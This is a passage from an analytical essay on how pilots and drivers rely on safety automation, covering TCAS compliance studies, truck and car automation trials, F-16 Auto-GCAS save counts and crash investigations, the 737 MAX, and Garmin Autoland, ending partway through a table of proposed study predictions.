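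Researchers had the same difficulty when TCAS was new. In 1991 the FAA recorded TCAS commands near Dallas/Fort Worth airport for two months. Two teams judged the recordings separately, according to *Test Results of Initial Installation of DATAS/TCAS Monitor* (Wapelhorst and Van Dongen, 1992). One team counted any visible reaction in the right direction as following the command, and its counts give 25 of 97 commands, or 26%. The other team, made up of TCAS engineers, counted a command as ignored if the pilot ignored its first part, even if the pilot responded after the command changed. That team found that pilots followed 12%.

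The largest data set comes from a US radar network. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first command was to climb or descend. It counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, a much easier test than Eurocontrol's. Pilots complied in 56% of the encounters.

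| Recordings | What counted as following the command | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 1991 (Wapelhorst and Van Dongen) | Any visible reaction in the right direction | 26% |
| Boston, 2005–06, climb commands only (Kuchar and Drumm) | Response within 5 seconds, reaching 1,500 feet per minute | 13% |
| United States, 2008–16, climb and descend commands (Londner and Moss) | 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
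| Europe, strict method (Michalski and Drozdowski) | Required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 38% |
| Europe, lenient method (Michalski and Drozdowski) | Speed a prompt pilot could have reached by 8 seconds | 55% |

Under every definition in the table, a large share of professional pilots respond to the commands less promptly or less firmly than the designers assumed, even though they have a legal duty or at least a standing instruction to follow them. The percentages can't establish whether compliance has improved since 1991 or whether European pilots are more compliant than American pilots.

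### Pilots who complied by doing nothing

Londner and Moss's definition of compliance has a flaw that would also matter in a study of Auto-GCAS. An aircraft coming in to land is already descending. On approaches to parallel runways, when the aircraft was within a mile of the other one and already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, estimated compliance was 99.98% for commands to descend and about 4% for commands to climb.

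Few pilots obeyed a command to climb, understandably, because it meant giving up the landing. But the pilots with the nearly perfect score may have been no more obedient, because they could meet the definition of compliance by continuing their approach, as they would have done without a command. These two situations account for 14% of all encounters, enough to affect the total.

The Dallas team tried to deal with this by putting pilots who were "already complying" in a separate category, which came to 20% of the 97 commands. Even so, Wapelhorst and Van Dongen admit that some departing aircraft in the "responded" category were probably levelling off at 10,000 feet anyway.

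Reliance on a system is the difference between what a person does with it and what they would do without it, and a recording shows only the first. A pilot who pulls out of a strafing run as the chevrons appear might be responding to them, or might have pulled out then anyway. A researcher would need recordings of similar runs without the chevrons to tell which.

### What pilots say about the commands they don't follow

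Radar data do not include the pilot's reasons. Londner and Moss note that they did not know whether the pilot had seen the other aircraft, what the controller had said, or whether an earlier alert had prepared the pilot for the command. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study reasons either, and recommend separate research on them.

Eurocontrol had already asked pilots about this in 2017, and *TCAS RA Survey* summarizes the 3,800 voluntary replies from 90 countries. About 36% of the pilots had received a command in the previous five years, and 5% said they had been involved in an event where the crew did not follow one, or did not follow it as instructed. Allowing for pilots with several events, the analysts estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of commands.

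That is far below the 45% to 62% in Eurocontrol's radar data. The lenient scores suggest that pilots misjudged their weak responses rather than hid their failures. No response and opposite responses together made up about 10% of those scores, almost the same as the pilots' own figure. Most of the gap consists of weak responses, and a pilot who started to climb when told to climb probably remembers having obeyed. The match could be partly luck, because the survey was worldwide and included very short commands that the radar study left out. Still, it suggests that pilots can report fairly accurately whether they decided to ignore a command, but not how well they carried one out.

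With Auto-GCAS, pilots' answers should therefore be more reliable about switching the system off than about pulling up slightly later.

The survey is more useful for understanding pilots' reasons. In 45% of the cases pilots reported, they had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it themselves. In 15%, the command ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were too close to the ground. The analysts classed about 38% of the cases as possibly legitimate, but did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason. According to Londner and Moss, however, US crews may decline to respond if they have definitely seen the aircraft that triggered the command and can stay safely clear of it. The same action can therefore breach procedure in Europe but be acceptable in the United States, and radar data cannot distinguish the two cases.

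If seeing the other aircraft were the main reason pilots didn't follow commands, compliance should be worst at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and pilots can see each other more easily. Michalski and Drozdowski say their data contradict this explanation because pilots also failed to follow commands at high altitude. The totals do show this, but the type of failure differed with altitude. By the strict method, six of the 11 aircraft that received a climb command below 3,000 feet went the opposite way. Above 29,000 feet, only two of 28 did, while 20 responded too weakly. Pilots near the ground may have decided against the command, and pilots at cruising height may have accepted it but responded too cautiously. The numbers are small, and the strict method exaggerates opposite responses, so this is only a possibility.

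### Do unnecessary commands explain the disobedience?

Parasuraman and Riley argued that false alarms lead people to stop using automation. TCAS is a good test of this because many of its commands are unnecessary. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 commands recorded around five American metropolitan areas. About two thirds arose when aircraft passed 500 feet apart vertically, which is normal and legal between an airliner and a small aircraft flying by sight. Another 7% arose from the standard 1,000-foot spacing. Most of these commands required little or no change of path, so they disturbed pilots less than you would expect from their number.

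The pattern within the United States fits the theory. Compliance was 45% on approaches to parallel runways, where TCAS often issues commands that pilots do not need, and 62% elsewhere. But obeying is also inconvenient on parallel approaches, because a pilot who climbs has to attempt the landing again. Londner and Moss found that pilots were much less likely to comply when the command opposed the aircraft's current path (29%), including away from parallel runways. A pilot might refuse such a command because it seems unnecessary, is inconvenient, or takes longer to carry out.

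The comparison with Europe suggests that false alarms don't fully explain why pilots disobey commands. Kuchar and Drumm recorded one command for every 116 flight hours around Boston. Michalski and Drozdowski's European data work out to about one per 7,000 hours, although their figure includes hours at cruising altitude, when commands are rare. If frequent unnecessary commands were the main cause of disobedience, European pilots should comply much more often than American pilots. About 70% of European pilots moved at least weakly in the right direction when told to climb or descend, compared with 62% of American pilots away from parallel runways. The studies' definitions differ, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but it seems too small to result from such a large difference in exposure to unnecessary commands.

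With Auto-GCAS, the equivalent of a refused TCAS command would be an override or a switch turned off beforehand.

Simulators can reproduce some of this behaviour. Londner and Moss cite an experiment on simulated parallel approaches in which pilots complied 40% of the time, close to the 45% recorded on radar. In another simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (2013), Pritchett and Fleming found full compliance in 68% of runs. Their pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of a command's duration, so even a brief lapse could prevent full compliance. A simulator may therefore give a realistic rate if it reproduces the pilots' reasons for refusing, such as having a landing to complete.

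### Recordings of pilots who switched TCAS off

Transponders also report whether TCAS is working normally, giving warnings without commands, or not working. At Dallas in 1991, 15 of the 97 aircraft reported a reduced mode during or after a command. In five cases this lasted for a single radar sweep and could have been a glitch. The other ten aircraft, about 10% of the total, did not return to normal while in range.

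Wapelhorst and Van Dongen call it disturbing that 15 pilots switched TCAS off, and suspect that repeated alarms were to blame. Some commands changed after only a second or two, and each change set off another sound in the cockpit. Nearly half of the 15 had also ignored the command, about the same as the 44% in the whole sample. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest a general distrust of TCAS among those who switched it off, though 15 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

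Thirty years later in Europe, Michalski and Drozdowski found warnings-only mode on 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) over two weeks. TCAS was off, broken or absent on a further 1.4%. The much higher Dallas figure isn't directly comparable because it covers only pilots who had just received a command, not all flights. Michalski and Drozdowski also excluded warnings-only periods that were below 10,000 feet or shorter than five minutes, because pilots sometimes choose that mode to avoid unwanted commands on parallel approaches. Their figure therefore omits the deliberate switching that would tell us most about disuse.

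The number of days on which each aircraft reported warnings-only mode helped narrow down the causes of the remaining cases. Of the 414 aircraft that reported the mode, 291 did so on only one day, which suggests that a crew had chosen the wrong setting. Some reported it on as many as ten days, which points to a technical fault, since different crews are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The same reasoning could help with Auto-GCAS, which some F-16 units left off in the first year. If the system is off in one aircraft whoever flies it, the aircraft probably has a fault, and if it is off throughout a unit, the unit probably has a policy. The setting is likely to reflect a pilot's own opinion only when it follows that pilot from one aircraft to another. To apply this test, a researcher must know who was flying. Olszta and Olson explain that the American TCAS database removes each aircraft's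 identity and the day of the month to protect the privacy of pilots, controllers and operators. This protection is reasonable, but it also prevents researchers from following a pilot over time or comparing a pilot's answers with how that pilot flies.

### What video revealed about automatic braking in trucks

Research on trucks is closer to Auto-GCAS in that the trucks could brake without the driver. Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016), in *Field Study of Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance System Performance*, recorded 150 trucks on ordinary commercial routes for up to a year each between 2013 and 2015. Each truck carried one of two commercial systems that warn of a possible collision and can brake automatically. According to FleetOwner's *From anecdote to evidence* (2016), the study covered 169 drivers from seven companies, more than three million miles and about 6,000 activations. Before good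 data existed, safety managers tended to see such systems as an amazing solution, while drivers saw them as a nuisance or feared losing control to automation they did not trust.

Cameras filmed the road ahead and the driver's face. Grove and colleagues classified the activations by whether the system was tracking a real object and whether the driver needed to react immediately. The three categories were urgent activations, "advisory" ones with a real object but no immediate need to act, and false ones. Automatic braking and impact alerts were the most likely to be urgent. Drivers typically received more advisory alerts, which might help them stay aware of traffic but might also annoy them.

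This is more informative than a simple count, which would treat a phantom obstacle and an imminent crash as the same event. Researchers could sort Auto-GCAS activations in a similar way by comparing the flight path with the terrain. Urgency would be harder to judge, because it depends on whether the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Video of a truck driver's face helps somewhat, since a driver looking down when the brakes come on probably hadn't seen the danger. The video of an F-16's display shows what the pilot could have seen, but not where the pilot was looking.

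Grove and colleagues found no sign that drivers adapted their speed, following distance, braking or reaction time while using the systems, and the rate of activations did not change meaningfully over time. This is the best evidence from recordings against the prediction that people take more risks when a safety system protects them. However, drivers may have adapted within the first few days or before the recording began, and a year of steady behaviour afterwards would hide that change. Averages could also hide a small group of drivers who followed more closely.

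FleetOwner's columnist goes further, concluding that the systems work, partly because none of the 6,000 activations involved a collision. The true collision rate could still be as high as about one per 2,000 activations. More importantly, most activations were not urgent, so few would have ended in a crash without the system. The study did not ask drivers for their views, so it can't show whether those who had feared the systems came to trust them.

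### Car drivers' attention in the first and second fortnights

Trials with cars have found clearer signs of adaptation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The car could keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and steer within its lane. Drivers used these functions as they liked but still had to watch the road.

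*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and fuller report on the same trial, describes how analysts coded the video. For each second of driving on major roads at more than 25 miles per hour, they noted whether the driver was handling a phone, food, the car's controls or another object, and whether both hands were off the wheel. This took some judgement. One driver steered with a leg, and dark clothing against a dark interior made that hard to tell from not steering at all.

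In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be distracted or have their hands off the wheel when the car was steering than when they were driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more with the automation than they had in the first fortnight. A trial of a few days would have missed most of that change. But the third group was highly distracted from the beginning, so a trial that measured only change over time would have made that group seem the safest.

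It is hard to establish why the third group differed, because several things had changed by then. Volvo dealers had updated the cars' software twice during routine servicing, without the researchers asking them to. The first update made the automatic steering cut out less often, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers had also begun recruiting people by their weekly highway mileage, and their training now emphasised the automation's benefits instead of its limits. Reagan and colleagues suggest that this group may have become comfortable sooner because they drove a lot on roads where the automation works well. Individual habits could also matter. The third group held a phone 9% of the time, compared with less than 2% in the others, but it had only nine people, so one or two heavy phone users could account for much of that.

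Software changes, such as the fix for nuisance activations, would cause the same difficulty in a long study of Auto-GCAS. If pilots behaved differently after an update, researchers would need to know which version each aircraft carried before they could attribute the change in behaviour to experience.

### Whether the automation caused the distraction

Reagan and colleagues compared automated with manual driving by the same people in the same car, so differences between careful and careless drivers can't explain the results. But the drivers chose when to switch the automation on. They might have turned it on because they already wanted to answer a message. They may also have saved it for quiet roads, where they would be more relaxed anyway.

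AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes a trial in which thirty drivers took home a car with a kind of automation that was new to them. Cameras recorded them for six to eight weeks, and the researchers used several control conditions to allow for differences in roads, weather and traffic. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, but less when driving was demanding. The cars warned drivers more often as the weeks passed, which suggests that people were watching the automation less closely.

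Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving as time went on, but this increase did not depend significantly on the driving condition. Without controls, the researchers would probably have attributed it to the automation. The researchers suggest that drivers may have become comfortable with multitasking in an unfamiliar car. With 30 drivers, the trial could have missed a modest additional effect of the automation, and the rise in warnings still needs an explanation. Even so, a change after a safety system is introduced is weak evidence that the system caused it.

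If an F-16 pilot flies lower after a year with Auto-GCAS, the cause could be the system or the additional year of experience. To separate the two, researchers would need recordings from before the pilot received the system, and preferably recordings over the same period from pilots who never received it. Comparing the first and second halves of a trial, as was done with the Volvos, can detect growing complacency but does not show how people behaved before they had the automation.

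In surveys during the AAA Foundation's trial, drivers said that as they gained experience they became more willing to give up control and to drive without monitoring the automation closely, which agrees with the recorded warnings. People may admit this more readily to a researcher than to their employer. However, the drivers' stated trust did not appear to influence their reported attention or their intention to use the automation, so it was again a poor guide to behaviour.

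### From drivers and airline pilots to fighter pilots

The distracted Volvo drivers are the least relevant to Auto-GCAS. Their cars did much of the driving for long periods, so they had attention to spare, whereas an F-16 pilot with Auto-GCAS still has to fly the aircraft as before. Reagan and colleagues distinguish systems designed for comfort, such as automatic lane-keeping, from those designed to prevent crashes. A fighter pilot might still give less attention to the ground and more to the target, but that would be a much subtler change than picking up a phone.

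The truck drivers make a better comparison because they were professionals at work, with a system that intervened only in an emergency. Their following distance corresponds roughly to a pilot's height above the ground. But a truck driver gains very little by following closely, whereas a pilot can attack better or win a practice fight by flying lower. The lack of adaptation among truck drivers is therefore reassuring about people who have no strong reason to take extra risk, but less so about fighter pilots, who sometimes do.

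The TCAS recordings are a good reason to doubt that pilots' training protects them from the bad habits of drivers, since airline pilots are highly trained and still fell short of many commands. Michalski and Drozdowski's data also include 46 commands to "military and other" aircraft. By the lenient method, these pilots followed 41% and made no detectable response to 30%, compared with 59% and 6% for airlines. The difference in non-response is too large to be explained by chance, but the category is a mixture, and Michalski and Drozdowski do not say whether it includes any fighters. Military crews may also have had good reasons that the radar could not have recorded, such as an exercise in which they expected other aircraft to come close.

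## Counted saves, accident rates and accident investigations

The US Air Force publishes investigations of its F-16 crashes and announces the crashes it believes Auto-GCAS prevented. Pilots' opinions and flying habits matter mainly because they may affect these outcomes. But crashes and saves are both rare, and counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would have crashed without Auto-GCAS.

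### How many saves there have been

On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm put the total at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figure along with a contract to fit the system to Israel's F-16s. Earlier counts show how the total grew:

| Date of count | Aircraft | Pilots | Source |
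|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 | Air Combat Command |
| July 2020 | 10 | 11 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated | 11 | 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| December 2026 | 12 | 13 | NEWSru.co.il |

Air Combat Command dates the fourth save, that of the unconscious student in Arizona, to May 2016. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, also calls it the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave the July 2020 total, and its undated web page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, adds one more aircraft and pilot.

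The system therefore saved ten aircraft in its first six years and only two in the next six. If saves were equally likely at any time, this many would fall in the first six years only about 1% of the time. The most mundane explanation is that the latest figure is out of date. Lockheed Martin gives the same total on an undated web page, and its executive may have repeated it. Equipped aircraft may instead have flown less, or pilots may now watch the chevrons and pull up before the system has to, which would be an improvement that can't be identified from a count of saves.

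### What makes an activation a save

Most activations are not saves. If the field study's third-year figure of 34% held for all of its roughly 500 pilots, about 170 had experienced an activation, but the Air Force had counted only ten saves by July 2020. The Air Force does not seem to have published the criteria it uses to decide which activations prevented a crash.

The judgement requires predicting what the pilot would have done without the system. This is easy if the pilot stayed unconscious, because the aircraft would have continued on its path, but much harder if the pilot was awake.

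The system should act no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last safe moment. A pilot who had not noticed the danger by then, and needed the usual two seconds to react, would have been at least half a second too late. But a pilot who had noticed it a second before the system acted might have pulled up in time. In both cases, the aircraft's recorder would show that the pilot had not yet moved the stick.

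The Arizona save is among the strongest cases, although the student woke in time to add to the system's pull-up. A similar flight without a rescue suggests that the student would not have recovered unaided, though sceptics could argue otherwise.

In April 2018, a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, died while practising in Nevada. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash describes the F-16 flying upside down for about 22 seconds, some 5,500 feet above the ground. The pilot then pulled down into a half-loop, reached more than 8.5 g and passed out. The pilot did not deliberately move the controls for about five seconds, and began to move them again about one second before impact.

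The Thunderbird started much lower than the Arizona aircraft, so the two flights are not a matched pair. But the crash shows that a pilot can wake from this kind of blackout, start to recover and still hit the ground.

People also judge whether the system would have prevented past crashes. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Keithley, who commanded the squadron that tested Auto-GCAS, told Air Force Reserve Command that the system could have saved a test pilot and a photographer who died in a ground collision in 2001. This is easier to judge than a save because the pilot's actions are known right up to the crash. Only the software's response has to be predicted, and engineers can run the software again. The Air Force Research Laboratory's figure that the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions is therefore better supported than the count of saves in one respect, though it assumes that the system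 is working and switched on.

### Twelve saves against a forecast of 14

The Air Force forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft, ten lives and $530 million over the F-16's remaining life. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) also reports this forecast. The system has saved 12 aircraft so far, with years of service to come, so the forecast for aircraft was good and perhaps slightly cautious.

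The official count of 13 lives saved is not directly comparable with the forecast of ten, because it includes everyone aboard, as if nobody would have ejected. In the 34 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, 24 people died, or about 0.7 per crash, because some pilots ejected. The forecast of ten lives for 14 aircraft has the same ratio. At that ratio, the 12 crashes the system is credited with preventing would have killed eight or nine people.

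The predicted financial savings are harder to check. Air Combat Command reports Mapes's conclusion that each dollar spent on Auto-GCAS would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force valued an F-16 that it lost in 2023 at $29.4 million, and at that price 12 would be worth about $350 million. Whether that is 65 times the cost of Auto-GCAS depends on how much of the thirty years of research one counts.

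According to Lockheed Martin, the F-35 programme office expects Auto-GCAS to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. With more than 3,200 aircraft planned, that is about 0.8 per 100 aircraft, compared with 2.2 per 100 in the F-16 forecast. The F-35 forecast therefore assumes either a much safer aircraft or a less effective system, and Lockheed Martin does not say which. The table's counts cover only F-16s, so they can't be used to test the F-35 forecast.

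### Has the system "essentially solved" ground collisions?

Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that Auto-GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions". The laboratory limits this claim to the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer versions that received the system first.

Testing the statement would require comparing ground collisions per flying hour in those aircraft before and after they had the system. The Air Force does not appear to have published that comparison. The percentage of all losses caused by ground collisions is not an adequate substitute, partly because the official figures differ. The laboratory attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, while Lockheed Martin attributes 26% to them.

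The choice of baseline year matters too. *Aviation Mishaps Increase After Record Safe Year*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Air Force had 24 aviation mishaps in the most serious category in fiscal 2014, with two aircraft destroyed, and 35 in fiscal 2015, with seven destroyed, across all types of aircraft. For crewed aircraft, 2014 was the safest year on record, and 2015 was close to normal. Auto-GCAS entered service in September 2014, so comparing only these two years would make it look as if the system had made flying more dangerous.

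The 34 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004 provide a longer baseline for a rough test, about 0.7 per 100,000 F-16 flying hours. According to Air Combat Command, more than 600 aircraft had the system by 2016. If 600 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, a combined 120,000 hours a year, they would have had about five ground collisions by July 2020 and about ten by the end of 2026 at the old rate.

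Public records show three crashes since 2014 that might count against the system: the Thunderbird in 2018 and two aircraft in South Korea in 2023. If the old rate still applied, the chance of three or fewer crashes would be about 1%. Price is therefore right that something has improved a great deal, even if some of the assumed hours are wrong or the list is missing a crash.

The word "solved" is harder to defend. Three crashes instead of ten would be a reduction of about 70%, and one instead of ten would be 90%. The right figure depends on how one classifies the three crashes. The numbers are also too small to distinguish the laboratory's advertised 98% from Doby's forecast of 90%. For every 12 saves, a system that prevents 98% of crashes would be expected to miss about 0.2, and one that prevents 90% would miss about 1.3.

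The comparison also does not prove that Auto-GCAS caused the whole improvement, because the baseline ends ten years before the system arrived. Training, displays and the kind of flying F-16s do may all have changed in that time.

### Why bolder flying would produce more saves

The count of saves is the most widely quoted evidence that Auto-GCAS works, but misuse would make it rise. Let h be the number of times per 100,000 flying hours that pilots get into a situation that would end in a crash without the system, and let e be the fraction of those crashes that the system prevents. Then:

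saves = e × h

crashes = (1 − e) × h

If h stays at the old crash rate of 0.7 and e is 90%, there will be 0.63 saves and 0.07 crashes per 100,000 hours. Suppose pilots then start to fly lower because they have the system, and get into trouble twice as often. Saves double to 1.26 and crashes to 0.14, which is still only a fifth of the crash rate before Auto-GCAS. At 120,000 hours a year, crashes would go from one every 12 years to one every six, and the change would take decades to notice. Pilots would have to get into trouble ten times as often before the crash rate returned to its old level.

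The sum of saves and crashes is a better measure because it equals h. If pilots fly as they did before, that sum should match the old crash rate. By July 2020, about five events were expected, but there had been ten saves and perhaps one crash. Chance alone would produce ten or more events about 3% of the time, so the excess needs an explanation.

Both misuse and generous counting would produce this pattern. The system activated so many times that officials would only have to count as saves five activations in which the pilot would have recovered anyway. The flight hours could also be wrong, but to explain all ten saves, each aircraft would have had to fly about 400 hours a year, which is a lot for a fighter.

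Pilots' trust was very high by the third year of the field study. If trust made them bolder, saves should have become more frequent after that, but the count has risen by only two since July 2020. This is weak evidence against misuse, and only if the 2026 total is up to date.

### A Michigan crash without the system

An F-16 crash in December 2020 shows why investigators have to establish what equipment an aircraft carried. A pilot from the Wisconsin Air National Guard became disoriented at night in cloud and crashed in a Michigan forest. According to the U.S. Air Force's accident report, the aircraft did not have an automatic ground collision avoidance system. It had only an older function that warns the pilot when the remaining height falls to what a 4 g pull-up would need, plus a margin.

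That warning would not have sounded. It depends on a radar altimeter on the underside of the aircraft, which can't measure height at extreme attitudes. The Michigan aircraft banked as far as 135 degrees and at one point dived almost vertically. The crash is therefore evidence against the old warning, but it doesn't show whether Auto-GCAS works.

The aircraft had room to recover, though that may not be enough to conclude that Auto-GCAS would have prevented the crash. Investigators calculated that at 7,500 feet above sea level, in a 45-degree dive at 550 knots, a wings-level 7 g pull would have taken about 2,000 feet. The pilot pulled no more than about 4 g, which would have needed up to 4,000 feet, and the dive then steepened.

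But the pilot had also begun to realign the navigation system in flight after it failed to pick up GPS satellites. Auto-GCAS relies on that system for the aircraft's position, so an aircraft with Auto-GCAS might have been unprotected at that moment. This crash should therefore not be counted among those in which the system would have saved a life.

### Two losses in South Korea

In May 2023 the Air Force lost an F-16 equipped with Auto-GCAS. According to the U.S. Air Force's accident report, the aircraft partially lost electrical power about 11 seconds after takeoff from Osan Air Base, as the pilot was entering cloud. The fault corrupted the data from the navigation unit. The main artificial horizon still responded to the stick, but it showed the wrong attitude and gave no warning of a fault. When the pilot checked the backup, it showed a different attitude.

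The same power loss disabled Auto-GCAS and, when a disoriented pilot could have used it, the hand-triggered Pilot Activated Recovery System. The pilot came out of the cloud too low and too steep to recover, ejected 710 feet above the ground two minutes and 41 seconds after takeoff, and suffered minor injuries.

The pilot never tried the manual recovery. The system was unavailable, so pressing the button would have achieved nothing, and the pilot's trust in the system did not affect the result. A researcher who had only a list of which controls the pilot used might still record this as disuse.

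The crash also reveals a weakness that a count of saves does not. Auto-GCAS is most valuable to a disoriented pilot, but it depends on a navigation unit whose failure can disorient the pilot, so a single fault can cause the disorientation and also disable the system. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in flight tests without a failure. This is excellent evidence that the manoeuvre works once it starts, but not that the system will be available when a pilot needs it.

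Nine days before the crash, maintenance staff had responded to an Auto-GCAS failure on the same aircraft by replacing batteries in its navigation unit. The unit then passed its checks, but the same fault appeared on the accident flight. The investigators found no evidence that the earlier repair was relevant, but they could not determine what caused the power loss, so a connection remains possible.

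Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) describes this crash as the first of three F-16 mishaps in the country in nine months. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* covers the second, a similar crash in December 2023. A navigation unit failed in dense cloud about 13 minutes after takeoff, leaving the pilot with a backup horizon that had already been showing errors. A wingman relayed altitude and navigation information, but it conflicted with the backup horizon. The pilot became more disoriented and ejected over the Yellow Sea.

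Seventh Air Force does not mention Auto-GCAS, but the system had probably stopped working too, because it can't predict an escape path without reliable navigation data. Officials said they did not believe the South Korean mishaps were related, but two began with a failure of the same kind of unit. The Air Force has since been working to make flight instruments less vulnerable to brief power fluctuations, and has increased training in recognising instrument failures.

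Whether these two losses count as controlled flight into terrain depends partly on the definition, because neither aircraft was fully working. Leaving them out makes the claim "essentially solved" look much stronger, but a squadron that wants to know how often it will lose an aircraft flown by a disoriented pilot should include them.

### Has an F-16 crashed with Auto-GCAS switched off?

The Thunderbird crash most needs explaining. Aviation Safety Network lists the aircraft as a Block 52, and in 2012 the Air Force planned to fit Auto-GCAS to every F-16 of that version. The system was also built to keep a pilot who passes out from flying into the ground, and the laboratory's definition of a ground collision explicitly includes loss of consciousness.

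The investigators attributed the crash to the blackout and named two contributing factors: flying upside down had reduced the pilot's tolerance of high g, and the muscle-straining that pilots use to stay conscious was less effective as a result. They did not list the absence, failure or disengagement of Auto-GCAS as a cause or contributing factor. The aircraft's version does not establish whether it had the system or whether the system was on. If the aircraft did have it, the display team may have left it off because they fly upside down near the ground and in tight formation, but this is a guess.

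No published investigation appears to attribute an F-16 crash to a pilot or unit having switched Auto-GCAS off, but this is weak evidence that disuse is harmless. Some units did fly with the system off in the first year. If a tenth of all flying in equipped aircraft took place that way, those 12,000 hours a year would produce about one ground collision every 12 years at the old rate, so disuse could be common without showing up in the accident record.

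The expected number of crashes would be even lower if pilots switch the system off mainly for tasks such as close formation, when they may be in less danger of hitting the ground than usual. If a pilot crashed after forgetting to turn it back on, investigators could detect that only if a record of the switch's position survived the impact.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and assumptions about pilots' responses

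Accidents are poor evidence for predictions about what "some pilots" will do, but they can refute an assumption about what pilots will do in a particular emergency. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered this software on two airliners, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

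The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment and issued recommendations in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull back on the control column, and use the electric trim to correct it. If the problem continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a tail surface that moves by itself. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond this way, it classed the hazard as less serious than it otherwise would have.

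Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but it simulated only the nose-down movement, not the sensor failure that could cause it. On the accident flights, that failure also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

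The day before the first crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, eventually switched off the electric trim, and landed safely. This showed that pilots could respond as Boeing expected, but Boeing had assumed in its assessment that they would do so reliably. The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider the combined effect on pilots of all the alerts a failure can trigger, and that regulators develop better ways to check assumptions about how pilots will respond.

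Before the May 2023 F-16 crash, too, people had prepared for a simpler failure than the one that happened. The pilot had practised for navigation failures in a simulator that same month, but only with displays that had frozen or failed, never with one that kept moving while showing wrong information.

For Auto-GCAS, the equivalent assumption would be that a conscious pilot can recognise a mistaken recovery and override it in time. The system's monitors and its "do no harm" rule should make such recoveries very rare, so hardly any pilots will have tested this assumption. Pilots who say in a survey that they could override the system are making the same kind of prediction as Boeing did.

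### What the crew did when Autoland took over

Garmin's Autoland is a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops without a pilot's help. Its main purpose is to save passengers whose pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically because of the low cabin pressure and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It also broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, which early news reports repeated.

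According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and able to fly. They chose to leave the system in control because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and judged that taking over would add to the risk.

One flight can't show how pilots in general will behave, and an operator has reason to present its crew's decision favourably. But the flight is a clear example of reliance, since the pilots had an alternative and decided against it. It also doesn't fit the usual categories well. Autoland's designers mainly had an incapacitated pilot in mind, so leaving the system on might count as misuse under Niedober and colleagues' broad definition, even though it was arguably the most cautious choice available.

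The flight would be just as hard to count as a save. Autoland landed the aircraft in an emergency, but two capable pilots were at the controls and might well have landed it themselves. Anyone who relied on the radio message would have recorded two incapacitated pilots and a certain crash avoided, because only the crew's account shows that they had a choice about whether to let Autoland land.

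## A study that could confirm or refute the predictions

To test the predictions about Auto-GCAS, researchers would need both flight recordings and explanations from the same pilots, starting before their aircraft had the system. Recordings alone would not be enough, just as no one could tell from the King Air's flight path why its crew left Autoland in control. The Air Force's field study began a few months after the system was fielded and relied on pilots' own accounts, so it could not test whether pilots had started to fly lower.

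Researchers would also have to decide in advance which results would count against each prediction, and put a number on "some pilots" in two of them. The thresholds below are illustrative. Fighter pilots and safety officers would be better judges of the thresholds than researchers, but they too would have to settle them before anyone saw the data.

| Prediction | What to measure | What to compare it with | What would refute it |
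|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trust grows with experience | Trust every six months, with flights and activations counted separately | The same pilots' first scores | Scores do not rise with flights or with activations |
| 2. Pilots accept a system that does not act too early | Pilots' rating of each activation, and whether they cut it short | Activations that began earlier and later, relative to the last safe moment | Pilots reject late activations as often as early ones |
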